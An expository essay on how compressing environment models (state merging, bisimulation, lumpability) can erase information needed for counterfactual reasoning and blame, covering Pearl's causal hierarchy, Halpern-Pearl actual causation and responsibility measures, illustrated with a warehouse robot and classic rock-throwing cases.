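# When compressing an environment model destroys the information needed to assign blame

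## Environment models, logs and the question of blame

An environment model describes how an agent's surroundings respond to its actions. For each situation and each action available in it, the model gives the possible next situations and the probability of each. Planning software uses such a model to simulate actions before the agent acts. Investigators can also use one to work out why a machine has hurt someone.

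Environment models can seldom keep every detail. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) defines a world model, the usual name for a learned environment model, as a compression of the physical world's state transitions under limited computing power. One common way to compress is to treat situations that lead to the same future as one. This does not make planning worse. But blame for an accident depends on how the accident came about, and situations with the same future can have quite different pasts. A model may therefore work well for choosing actions and still be too coarse to explain past ones.

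### A robot and its log

Suppose a warehouse robot has three ways to reach a loading bay. It can drive fast down aisle 1, drive slowly down aisle 1, or take aisle 2. If it drives fast in aisle 1, a worker steps out in front of it with probability 0.15 and it skids with probability 0.15, but the two never happen together. If it drives slowly there, the same worker steps out with probability 0.15 and the robot does not skid. Aisle 2 has a different worker, who steps out with probability 0.30 regardless of what happens in aisle 1. The robot collides if a worker steps out in front of it or it skids, and otherwise its path is "clear".

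| Option | Worker in aisle 1 steps out | Robot skids | Worker in aisle 2 steps out | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, aisle 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Slow, aisle 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Aisle 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

This is a small Markov decision process, the standard mathematical form of an environment model. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) defines such a process by a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a probability of starting in each state, and a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state's probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A planner looks for the policy (a rule that picks an action in each state) with the highest expected total reward. If only collisions count,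 the robot should go slowly down aisle 1.

A log records the states the system passed through and the actions it took, in order, during a single run. One log of the robot might read "start, fast in aisle 1, skid, collision". The question of blame concerns this one run, out of all the possible runs that the table covers.

*Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) proposes that every robot carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of an aircraft flight recorder. A draft standard for the device, *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022), specifies timestamped records of sensor data, motor commands, the positions the joints actually reached, and the robot's decisions, "ideally with the reasons for those decisions". Storage is finite, so new records overwrite old ones. According to *Robot Accident Investigation*, an aircraft recorder typically keeps 17 to 25 hours of data, and a car's event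 recorder as little as 30 seconds.

The builder can compress the model by merging the three dangerous states into one state, "danger", because all three end in the same way.

| Option | Danger | Clear |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, aisle 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Slow, aisle 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Aisle 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Each option carries the same risk of collision as before, and driving slowly in aisle 1 is still the best choice. But driving fast in aisle 1 and taking aisle 2 now have identical rows, which no longer distinguish a skid from a worker.

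The effect of a merge on blame depends on where it happens. If the robot's planner runs on the merged table but the investigators keep the detailed one, they can still use camera footage to tell a skid from a worker. If the investigators' own model is merged, they have the footage but no category for what it shows, though they can build a better model. A merge in the log is worse, because if the recorder takes its entries from the planner's states, it stores only "danger", and no later model can recover the skid. Discussions of compression tend not to distinguish these cases. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, for instance, says that compression should keep the causal and physical information that later reasoning and control require and discard the rest. This is sound advice only once someone has decided what the later reasoning is for.

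### Seeing, doing and imagining

People use a model to answer three kinds of question, which are easily confused. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who first distinguished them systematically, calls them association, intervention and counterfactuals in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). An association question is about what tends to occur together, such as how often fast runs ended badly in the past. An intervention question is about what would happen if someone imposed an action, such as making the robot drive fast. The answers can differ, because a supervisor might allow fast driving only on days when the aisles are empty, which would make it look safer in the record than it is. A counterfactual question is about one run that has already happened, such as whether a robot that drove fast and crashed would have crashed had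 it gone slowly.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) works through a medical case in which a single model gives very different answers at the three levels. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease. A drug helps the resistant patients and harms everybody else. Doctors tend to prescribe it to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant patients show. The drug therefore looks excellent in the records, where 74% of treated patients survive, against 32% of untreated patients. If a health official gave it to everyone, 25% would survive, and if the official withheld it from everyone, 40% would. Among the patients who went without the drug and died, it would have saved about 2%. This is the number a grieving family would want to know, and it differs from both the survival rates in the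 records and the results of the official's interventions.

Bareinboim and colleagues compute it with a structural causal model. The model has variables of interest, an equation that determines each variable from its direct causes, and background noise. The noise represents chance factors outside the model, with a probability for each of their possible values. It is the only source of randomness, so once its value is fixed, the equations determine all the variables.

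A counterfactual then takes three steps, which the literature calls abduction, action and prediction. The analyst infers from the log which values the noise could have had in that run, and how probable each now is. Next the analyst replaces the equation for the action with the alternative action and leaves every other equation alone. Finally the analyst recomputes the outcome with the inferred noise. If e stands for the log, u for a value of the noise and x′ for the alternative action, then

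The probability of outcome y under x′, given e, is the sum of P(u | e) over every u for which the equations yield y when x′ is in force.

The factor P(u | e) separates this from an ordinary forecast, which would use P(u), the distribution of the noise before anyone saw how the run turned out. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* gives the example of a robot grasping an object. Changing the direction of the grasp should change how the object moves afterwards, but not its mass or friction. If those differ between the two runs, the comparison no longer isolates the effect of the decision. According to the article, without a sound inference about the noise, a supposed counterfactual is "only conditional generation with causal language attached".

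Several video models that predict what a car's camera will see are said to be capable of counterfactual prediction. Users give the model the opening seconds of a recorded drive and a different trajectory, and it generates a continuation. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* that this procedure ignores the rest of the log. If a red car came out of a side street just after the opening seconds, the model gets no information about it and may leave it out. The output therefore answers an intervention question, which is what tends to follow the new trajectory. Incident analysis and liability assessment need the answer to a counterfactual question, which is what would have happened on that particular drive if the car had followed the new trajectory.

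To measure the gap, the researchers needed to know what would have happened, which no road recording can show. So they staged 186 cases in a driving simulator and ran each one three times: as the original log, with the alternative trajectory and the same event, and with the alternative trajectory and no event. A prediction scores 0 if it matches the run without the event and 1 if it matches the run with it. The two models they tested, Vista and DrivingWorld, scored between 0.24 and 0.38 overall, closer to the run without the event. When the researchers transferred the later frames of the log to the new camera view and had the same models fill in only what was missing, the scores rose to between 0.64 and 0.70.

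The test is easy because the prediction window lasts one second and the other vehicles follow a fixed script. Most of the inference about the noise therefore consists of redrawing recorded objects from a new angle. An inquiry into a real crash would often have to work out how another driver would have reacted, which no footage can show.

### Why experiments do not settle the matter

Using the whole log is necessary but not sufficient, because the inference about the noise also depends on the equations, and different equations can fit all the same data. Bareinboim and colleagues show this with two coins. The first coin decides whether a patient gets a treatment. In model A, the second coin alone decides whether the patient lives. In model B, the side of the second coin that means survival for treated patients means death for untreated patients, and the other side does the reverse.

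| Second coin | A: treated | A: untreated | B: treated | B: untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | dies | dies | dies | survives |
| 1 | survives | survives | survives | dies |

In both models, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients survive, so a randomised trial of any size would show no effect. If a patient had the treatment and died, the second coin must have come up 0 in both models. When the outcome is recomputed with the treatment set to "no", the patient still dies in model A but lives in model B. The two models predict the same results for every possible observation and experiment, but they imply opposite answers about whether the treatment killed this patient. Bareinboim and colleagues connect the example to the question of who or what is to blame.

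The two-coin example is typical. Under the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, the central result of the same work, the three levels stay distinct for almost every structural causal model. Observations cannot settle every question about interventions, and observations and experiments together cannot settle every counterfactual. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability 0 of being one. One exception is a model in which the outcome simply copies the action, with no noise in between, so that experiments settle the counterfactuals too. The higher levels do determine the lower ones. As *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) sets out, the counterfactual level determines the interventional one, which in turn determines the observational one because mere observation is an intervention that changes nothing.

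Bareinboim and colleagues note that counterfactual questions can still be answered despite the theorem. But the theorem means that any answer depends on an assumption about the mechanism, and others may fairly ask where that assumption came from.

By this standard, a Markov decision process sits on the middle level. It can be used to answer intervention questions, because its transition probabilities give the chance of each next state if someone puts the system in a state and imposes an action. Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024) state in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* that such a model helps with prediction and planning but "is not sufficient to make counterfactual predictions". To make those, one rewrites the process as a structural causal model, in which the next state is a fixed function of the present state, the action and the noise: S(t+1) = f(S(t), A(t), U(t)).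 Many different functions f reproduce the same transition probabilities.

Lally and colleagues calculated how much the resulting answers can differ. In one toy process with three states, the log shows a step from state 0 to state 1, and the question is what would have followed had the system been in state 1 instead. From state 1, the system ordinarily moves to state 0 with probability 0.4 and to state 2 with probability 0.6. Across all the causal models that fit the transition table, the counterfactual probability of either move can be anything from 0 to 1. The Gumbel-max model, a popular choice of f, gives 0.35 and 0.65. Lally and colleagues prefer to add two assumptions. The first is that the outcome differs from the recorded one only if the change makes some alternative relatively more likely. The second is that, in the hypothetical run, the recorded outcome is never less likely than it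 ordinarily is, and an outcome that could have occurred but did not is never more likely than it ordinarily is. Under both assumptions, the probabilities are exactly 0.4 and 0.6. The assumptions look reasonable for many systems, but they cannot be confirmed from the transition table.

Over a long run, the log can also stop influencing the counterfactual. Kazemi and colleagues show that, under the Gumbel-max model, this happens at any step where the hypothetical state and action share no possible successor states with the state and action logged at the same time step. The calculation then returns the ordinary transition probabilities, though the result is still called a counterfactual. The log can regain its influence at a later step if the possible successors overlap again.

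All of this applies to the warehouse robot even before anyone merges states. Each value of its background noise can be treated as a complete list of what would happen under each of the three options. The detailed table allows twelve such lists, because the fast run has three possible outcomes, and the slow run and aisle 2 have two each. The table doesn't show whether a worker who steps out in front of a slow robot would also have stepped out in front of a fast one. It would be the same if a worker stepped out in front of a slow robot in exactly those runs in which a fast robot would have skidded.

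The example's description rules out that warehouse, because in aisle 1 the same worker steps out at either speed. That cuts the twelve lists to six, and the independence of the two aisles then determines the probability of each. An investigator asking whether the robot's speed, its route or the worker was to blame has to work from the log and these two facts about the mechanism.

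## How the choice of variables decides who is to blame

Lawyers usually start with the but-for test, under which an event caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without the event. Suppose the robot's log reads "start, fast in aisle 1, skid, collision". Skids and workers never coincide, so no worker stepped out in that run, and none would have stepped out if the robot had been slow. A slow robot also does not skid, so it would have reached the bay, and the speed was a but-for cause of the collision. If the log shows a worker instead of a skid, the same worker would have stepped out in front of a slow robot and the collision would still have happened, so the speed was not a but-for cause.

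The test gives the wrong result when there is a backup. In a case from *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and shatters it. Billy is waiting with his own rock and would have thrown it if Suzy had not thrown hers. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so her throw fails the test even though she threw the only rock.

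### Two throwers and one bottle

In the most commonly discussed version, both children throw. Suzy's rock hits the bottle first. Billy's aim is just as good, and his rock would have broken the bottle a moment later. Most people say Suzy's throw caused the bottle to break and Billy's did not. Whether a formal definition gives the same answer depends on the variables in the model.

The simplest model has three variables, each either 1 (yes) or 0 (no): ST for "Suzy throws", BT for "Billy throws" and BS for "bottle shatters". Its only equation is BS = ST or BT. Swapping the two names leaves the model unchanged, so no definition that works from the equations can single out Suzy. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) points out that the same model also fits a case in which both rocks hit at the same instant, where it would be reasonable to call both throws causes.

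A richer model adds SH for "Suzy's rock hits" and BH for "Billy's rock hits the intact bottle".

| Variable | Equation | Value in this run |
|---|---|---|
| ST | background noise | 1 |
| BT | background noise | 1 |
| SH | SH = ST | 1 |
| BH | BH = BT and not SH | 0 |
| BS | BS = SH or BH | 1 |

The best-known definition of an actual cause comes from Pearl and Joseph Halpern, also a computer scientist, and exists in three versions. The latest is the simplest. According to Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ, in a model M with background noise u, under three conditions:

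1. X = x and φ both happened.
2. There is an alternative value x′, and a set W of other variables whose actual values were w, such that φ would not have happened if X had been x′ while W stayed at w. In symbols, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
3. No smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions. (X can stand for several variables at once.)

If W is empty, the second condition is the but-for test. The third condition excludes irrelevant parts from a cause, so "dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing" does not count as the cause of a fire.

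In the five-variable model, take W to be BH and hold it at 0, its actual value, since Billy's rock did not hit. If Suzy does not throw, neither rock hits and the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. No choice of W makes Billy's throw a cause, because whichever variables are held at their actual values, Suzy's rock still hits and the bottle breaks whether or not he throws. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) describes this device as a way to follow one causal path by fixing the variables off it.

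The three-variable model has no variable BH to hold fixed. If Suzy does not throw, Billy's throw still breaks the bottle, and holding BT at its actual value of 1 only ensures that it does. Neither throw is therefore a cause by itself. Changing both throws saves the bottle, so the pair is the cause, and Halpern calls each throw "part of" a cause.

The two earlier versions are more permissive about W. They let the analyst suppose, contrary to fact, that Billy did not throw, in which case whether the bottle shatters depends on Suzy. To limit this freedom, they also require that φ still happen under the supposition when X has its actual value, even if other variables are reset to their actual values. This requirement rules out Billy as a cause in the five-variable model. If we suppose that Suzy did not throw and reset BH to its actual value of 0, the bottle stays whole even though Billy throws.

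| Test | Three variables | Five variables |
|---|---|---|
| But-for, one event at a time | neither throw | neither throw |
| Original and updated Halpern-Pearl | both throws | Suzy's throw |
| Modified Halpern-Pearl | the two throws together | Suzy's throw |

Halpern and Pearl had to update the original version because of a case in which A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C shoots a prisoner dead with another gun. Under the original version, A's loading counts as a cause of the death because we may suppose that B fired and C did not. The updated version requires that the prisoner would still have died if only C's action had changed. He would not have, because B never fired, so A's loading is not a cause. The modified version reaches the same answer more directly because it never lets us suppose that B fired.

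Halpern admits that he knows no convincing argument that any definition is the right one, and offers only evidence that his is useful. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, call the dependence on the model "a feature of our model, not a bug", because people can then argue about which model better represents the case, as they do in court. Only variables that the equations determine can be causes, so oxygen cannot have caused a fire in a model that takes oxygen for granted, and a skid cannot be a cause in a model that has no variable for skidding.

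### How stable the answers are

Adding a variable to a model can shift the blame to either of two candidate causes. In an example from Halpern's 2015 article, lightning strikes a forest while an arsonist drops a match, and either would have burned it down. If the model has variables only for the lightning, the match and the fire, the lightning and the match form a cause together under the modified definition, as the two throws did. Suppose we add a variable for "match but no lightning", and let the fire start if there is lightning or if this new variable is 1. The fire still occurs in the same circumstances. But the new variable was 0 in this run, and the definition allows us to hold it at 0. Removing the lightning then prevents the fire, so the lightning is a cause by itself. The match is no longer part of any cause, because the lightning burns the forest with or without it.

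By symmetry, a variable for "lightning but no match" would leave the match as the only cause. Two expert witnesses could therefore agree on all the conditions under which the forest burns and still clear different parties. Halpern accepts this result, arguing that a modeller who adds such a variable has shown an interest in how the fire came about. That describes the modeller fairly, but it doesn't give the court a reason to share that interest.

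In *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011), Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock asked whether the answer could go back and forth as variables were added one by one. If so, they said, a lawyer should be able to object to any particular model in the series. They suspected that a new variable matters only if it changes the pattern of causal paths. SH and BH change it by creating a path from Suzy's throw, through her hit, to Billy's failure to hit.

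Three years later, Halpern (2014) answered the question in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*. He considers only conservative extensions, which add variables but leave each old variable with the same value as before, for every background noise and every setting of the other old variables. He proves that, under the updated definition, there is an infinite sequence of models M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on, each a conservative extension of the one before, such that A = 1 is a cause of B = 1 in the odd-numbered models but not in the even-numbered ones, even though the run is the same in all of them.

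In the first model, M₀, A and B both equal 1 and neither depends on the other. M₁ adds a variable X, which is 1 in this run, and sets B to 0 if A and X are both 0. While X stays at 1, B still doesn't depend on A. But the updated definition lets the analyst suppose that X was 0, and then B does depend on A, so A = 1 is a cause. M₂ adds Y, which copies X. B is now 0 if A, X and Y are all 0, and also if A is 1 while X and Y disagree. Supposing X = 0 makes Y = 0 as well, but the definition's extra check restores Y to its actual value of 1. X and Y then disagree, so B is 0 even though A = 1. A = 1 is therefore no longer a cause, and adding another pair of variables repeats the cycle.

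This construction does not affect the modified definition, which never allows the supposition X = 0. But the forest fire example shows that adding variables can change this definition's results too.

Halpern calls the theorem "somewhat disconcerting" but doubts that it matters in practice, because the new variables affect what counts as a cause only by taking abnormal values. He therefore considers a stricter form of the updated definition, in which a hypothetical situation counts as evidence of a cause only if it is at least as normal as what really happened. If any departure of a new variable from its equation makes a situation less normal, then a single event that is not a cause in M is not a cause in any conservative extension of M. Adding variables can still turn a cause into a non-cause, but adding more cannot turn it back. Combined causes, such as "both scanners recorded the vote",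 are an exception because they can go from non-cause to cause and then to non-cause again. Halpern grants that the assumption about normality is "clearly quite a strong one".

This result also implies that, under the same assumption, any single event that is a cause in the detailed model remains a cause when other variables are dropped. Dropping SH and BH makes Billy a cause, but Suzy remains one. This kind of simplification therefore risks blaming someone falsely. The result applies only when the builder removes whole variables and leaves the relations among the rest intact. It doesn't cover merging the skid and the worker into "danger", because the event to be judged is then no longer in the model.

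### Degrees of responsibility and degrees of blame

Classifying each event only as a cause or not a cause doesn't distinguish a voter in a landslide from one who broke a tie. In 2004, Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed assigning each event a degree of responsibility instead. The degree is 0 if the event is not a cause. Otherwise it is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things one must change or hold fixed before the outcome depends on the event. If candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, seven of A's voters must switch before another of A's voters becomes decisive, when the count is 10 to 9. Each of A's voters therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1/8, compared with 1 if the vote had been 10 to 9.

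*Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) calculates that Suzy's throw scores 1/2 in the five-variable rock model, because one must hold BH fixed. Billy's throw scores 0. In the three-variable model, both throws score 1/2, because one must first remove the other child's throw. The two extra variables therefore change only Billy's score.

Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as the average of its degree of responsibility over the situations it thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely it thought each one. Suppose that both children know the other will throw, and each thinks that either rock is equally likely to arrive first. Each then expects a responsibility of 1/2 or 0 with equal probability, so both have a degree of blame of 1/4. Suzy's responsibility turned out to be higher than Billy's only because her rock was faster. An inquiry that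 reports both numbers needs a model of what happened to calculate responsibility, and also a record of what the agent believed to calculate blame.

Baier, Klatt and colleagues (2025), in *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety*, criticize the formula because it depends only on the easiest way to make the event decisive, not on how many ways there are. A system state that is decisive in a single combination of three states scores higher than one that is decisive in hundreds of combinations of four. They prefer the Shapley value from game theory, which is calculated by imagining a player who gains control of the states one at a time and tries to prevent the failure. A state's value is the fraction of all possible orders in which gaining control of that state makes prevention possible.

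### When several agents act in turn

Unlike rock-throwers, who act once and independently, robots, drivers and doctors react to each other. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) studied how the tests work in such cases in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. They took Markov decision processes with several agents, each of which sees only part of the state, and rewrote them as Gumbel-max structural causal models.

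Their argument uses two poisoning examples. In one, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and will use the second only if the water is not already poisoned. The assassin uses the first chance, and the victim dies. Without the first poisoning, the assassin would have used the second chance and the victim would still have died, so the first poisoning is not a but-for cause. The smallest but-for cause is the combination of poisoning the water the first time and not poisoning it the second time. It is odd to list a decision not to poison among the causes of a death by poison. The modified Halpern-Pearl definition avoids this by holding the second decision fixed.

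In the other example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water. The assassin sees this and poisons the wine. Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, the bodyguard's choice of the water is a cause of the death, because with the poison held fixed in the wine, an antidote in the wine would have saved the victim. But the assassin would always have poisoned the drink without the antidote, so the bodyguard could not have changed the outcome.

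Triantafyllou and colleagues derive two requirements from these cases. First, an action can be part of a cause only if its agent would have had the same information in the hypothetical run as in the real one. Second, no smaller combination of cause and supporting circumstances would also have changed the outcome. Their definition starts from a but-for cause, keeps the actions taken on unchanged information as the cause, and treats the rest as circumstances. This makes the first poisoning the cause in one case and the assassin's poisoning of the wine the cause in the other. This sorting requires the model to have a variable for what each agent knew, so the answer again depends on an added variable.

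They also found that an agent can lower its degree of responsibility by planning to offend again. The assassin with two chances scores 1/2, because one must also change what the assassin would have done at the second chance, while an assassin who would have tried only once scores 1. The researchers remove this advantage by not counting an agent's own later actions among the circumstances.

The researchers simulated a card game called TeamGoofspiel to see how often the definitions differ. In each round a prize card is turned up, each of four players bids a card, and the team with the higher total takes the prize. The researchers treated one team's players as the agents and asked which of their bids caused the team not to win. They examined 50 games for each of five deck sizes, from four to eight cards.

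With six cards, the two agents make twelve bids. In at least half of those games, the modified Halpern-Pearl definition treated two or more bids as part of a cause when the first requirement classes them as circumstances, and the but-for test did this to three or more. Most of the games had at least 13 causes under the Halpern-Pearl definition, and in most of them four or more causes broke the second requirement. When the researchers corrected the violations, the largest change in the agents' degrees of responsibility in any game was between 50% and 112%, depending on the formula for responsibility. These figures can exceed 100% because they add the changes for both agents. Typical changes were smaller. For Chockler and Halpern's formula, enforcing the second requirement altered the result in only one of the 250 games.

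The experiment measures disagreement with the researchers' own requirements, so someone who thinks the bodyguard did contribute to the death would not call all of these violations errors. The researchers also assumed that the exact background noise and every player's strategy were known, but an accident investigator rarely has this information. Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, relaxed the assumption about noise. They compare Suzy to a car's autopilot and Billy to the human supervising it, and estimate responsibility by averaging over the noise values that fit the log. Their search method nearly always beat simpler ones, but where the log contained too little information about the noise, even unlimited computing power might not have produced a good estimate.

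In later work, the same group studies how an action had its effect. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, simulate the treatment of a sepsis patient by a clinician and an AI assistant. The treatment fails, but it would have succeeded with 82% probability if the clinician had overruled the AI at step 10 and given drugs to raise blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation. Part of this gain would have come from the change in the patient's condition, and part from the different decisions the clinician and the AI would have made afterwards.

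To separate the two, the researchers imagine a mixed run. The patient gets the original treatment at step 10, but from then on the clinician and the AI act as they would have acted after the alternative. Let y be the actual outcome, Y(alt) the outcome after the alternative action, and Y(mix) the outcome of the mixed run, with averages E taken over the noise values that fit the log. Then

E[Y(alt)] − y = (E[Y(mix)] − y) + (E[Y(alt)] − E[Y(mix)]).

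The first bracket is the effect that runs through the agents' later decisions, and the second is the effect through the patient's state. Here they are 0.374 and 0.446, or 45.6% and 54.4% of the total. The two effects always add up to the total because E[Y(mix)] cancels. Their values, like other counterfactuals, depend on an assumption about the noise. The split also requires separate variables for the later decisions and the later states. A model that went straight from step 10 to the outcome could at best give the total effect of 0.82.

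### When more detail does not help

So far, extra variables have mostly improved the answers. The philosopher Stephen Yablo argued in the 1990s that a cause can also be too specific. A pigeon trained to peck at anything red sees a scarlet card and pecks. In Yablo's view it pecked because the card was red, since it would have pecked at a crimson card too. A cause should be proportional to its effect, which means just specific enough to bring it about.

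The Halpern-Pearl definition does not enforce this. If the card's colour variable has the values scarlet, crimson and green, then "scarlet" is a cause, because the pigeon would not have pecked had the card been green. If the values are "red" and "not red", then "red" is a cause. Halpern and Pearl say that their third condition strips out "irrelevant, over-specific details", but it does so by dropping whole events, such as the sneeze, and cannot replace "scarlet" with "red".

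One reply to Yablo is that the card's being scarlet did cause the peck, and that "red" is just a more helpful explanation because the listener can learn from it what else would have worked. Another is that proportionality depends on which alternatives are available. If the experimenter had only a scarlet card and a green one, "scarlet rather than green" fits the pigeon's behaviour as exactly as "red rather than not red". On that view, a modeller cannot use proportionality to decide which values to include, because the modeller must choose the values before applying it.

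In an example from Halpern's 2015 article, finer variables do mislead. An engineer flips a switch, which sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives either way. If one variable records which track the train took, flipping the switch is not a cause of the arrival. If there are instead two variables, "took the left track" and "took the right track", we can hold "took the left track" at its actual value of 0 while supposing that the engineer left the switch alone. The train then takes neither track and never arrives, so the flip counts as a cause. To exclude this result, Halpern has to rule that it is abnormal for a train not to follow the switch.

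In the warehouse case, proportionality favours merging the skid and the worker into a single variable, "danger", which fits the collision as "red" fits the peck. But proportionality concerns only how well a cause fits its effect, and investigators also ask what caused the danger.

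## Merging states without changing any prediction

Whether merging states leaves predictions intact depends on which states are merged. This is easiest to see in a Markov chain, a Markov decision process without the choice of actions, so each state has just one row of probabilities. *Lecture 33* (Knill, 2011) describes the weather in the Land of Oz as a chain with three states.

| Today | Rain tomorrow | Nice tomorrow | Snow tomorrow |
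|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Nice | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Snow | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Suppose a forecaster merges rain and snow into one state, "bad". A nice day follows either rain or snow with probability 1/4, so the forecaster doesn't need to know which it was to predict whether the next day will be nice.

| Today | Bad tomorrow | Nice tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Nice | 1 | 0 |

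The mathematicians John Kemeny and Laurie Snell called this property lumpability. Let P(C | s) be the total probability of moving from state s into a block C, which is the sum of P(s′ | s) over all the states s′ in C. A grouping is strongly lumpable if

P(C | s) = P(C | t) for every two states s and t in the same block, and for every block C.

These shared values are the transition probabilities of the merged chain. According to the Kemeny-Snell theorem, as Chakraborty (2026) states it in *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics*, the merged process is Markov for every starting distribution if and only if the grouping is strongly lumpable.

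Merging nice and snowy days into "no rain" fails the test, because rain follows a nice day with probability 1/2 but a snowy day with probability only 1/4. After a day without rain, the chance of rain tomorrow now depends on earlier days, so a table that lists only today's merged state cannot give the right forecast. If it rained yesterday but not today, today is equally likely to be nice or snowy, and the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.375. After two days without rain following a rainy day, the chance is 0.30, because the second day is probably snowy. After three it is about 0.32, and it keeps changing by smaller amounts with each further day without rain.

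In *Non-Markovianity and negative entropy production rates*, Strasberg and Esposito (2018) also point out that transition probabilities calculated for such a process at a later step can depend on how the system started, so they may be wrong for a system that started differently. Sometimes the memory is short. In a four-state example from Geiger and Temmel's *Lumpings of Markov chains, entropy rate preservation, and higher-order lumpability* (2012), the chance of moving from block A to block B is 0.2 if the previous state was also in A and 0.1 if it was in B. Earlier states make no difference, so a table with one row for each pair of successive blocks would be enough.

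Strongly lumpable chains are rare in the sense that, for any given grouping, they form a set of measure zero, as Geiger (2022) notes in *Information-Theoretic Reduction of Markov Chains*. But symmetry in a system can guarantee that a grouping is strongly lumpable. In Chakraborty's example, numbered balls sit in two urns, and each step moves one randomly chosen ball to the other urn. If the first urn holds k of the N balls, its count falls with probability k/N, whichever balls they are, so one can merge all arrangements with the same count. With 100 balls, this reduces 2¹⁰⁰ states to 101. In the long run, specifying the arrangement takes 100 bits, while specifying the count takes only about 4.4. The other 95.6 bits would not improve any forecast of the count.

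### Merging the robot's dangerous states

In a decision process, the agent might take any of its actions, so merged states have to match under all of them. They must also match in reward and in label, where a label is a fact about a state that the model's users want to keep, such as "collision". States s and t are bisimilar if they have the same labels and, for every action a and every block C,

R(s, a) = R(t, a) and P(C | s, a) = P(C | t, a).

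This definition sounds circular because states are equivalent if they lead to equivalent states. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012) avoids the circularity by defining bisimulation as the largest relation that satisfies the condition. The paper reports that Robert Givan, Thomas Dean and Matthew Greig showed in 2003 how to find this relation by partition refinement, which starts with all the states in one block and splits blocks only where the condition fails.

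To run it on the warehouse robot, we need the full list of states: "start", "worker 1" and "worker 2" (a worker steps out in aisle 1 or aisle 2), "skid", "clear", "collision" and "bay". Once a worker has stepped out or the robot has skidded, every action leads to "collision". From "clear", every action leads to "bay". The run ends at "collision" or "bay". The reward is −1 at "collision" and 0 everywhere else, and the only labels are "collision" and "bay".

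| Round | Reason for splitting | Blocks after the round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none yet | all seven states together |
| 1 | different labels or rewards | {collision}, {bay}, {start, worker 1, skid, worker 2, clear} |
| 2 | different probabilities of entering a block | {collision}, {bay}, {start}, {clear}, {worker 1, skid, worker 2} |
| 3 | no differences left | unchanged |

In the second round, the algorithm splits the large block according to where each state leads. "Start" leads back into the large block under every action, "clear" leads to "bay", and the other three lead to "collision". In the third round, nothing distinguishes those three, so the algorithm stops. The three states form the block "danger", and adding their probabilities in the row for each action gives the merged table shown earlier.

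The algorithm merges as much as the definition allows because it never separates two bisimilar states. If all bisimilar states are still together before a round, any two bisimilar states have the same probability of entering each block, so the round does not split them. The running time grows in proportion to the number of actions times the cube of the number of states, which is too slow for a very large model. *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) gives an algorithm that can work from a compact description of the model without listing all the states.

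Ordinary bisimulation requires two states to agree under every action, so even a very bad action can keep them apart. *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019) therefore introduces on-policy bisimulation, which compares states only under one fixed policy. This permits more merging but can lose information about actions the policy never takes. Suppose the robot had an emergency brake that prevents half of the collisions after a skid but comes too late in the two worker states. Ordinary bisimulation would then keep "skid" apart from the worker states. On-policy bisimulation, for a policy that never brakes, would still merge all three, and the merged model could not be used to tell that braking might have helped after a skid.

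### What the merged model preserves

Bisimilar states have the same optimal value, meaning the highest expected total reward that an agent can obtain from them. The proof takes a few lines. Let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be the factor by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay, and let Vₙ(s) be the best expected total over n steps from state s. Start with V₀(s) = 0 for every state. If Vₙ has the same value throughout each block C, call that value Vₙ(C). Then

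Vₙ₊₁(s) = the maximum over actions a of [R(s, a) + γ × the sum over blocks C of P(C | s, a) Vₙ(C)].

If s and t are bisimilar, every term in the square brackets is the same for both, so Vₙ₊₁(s) = Vₙ₊₁(t). Since V₀ is the same everywhere, by induction Vₙ is the same throughout each block for every n. As n grows, Vₙ approaches the optimal value, so the optimal value is also the same throughout each block.

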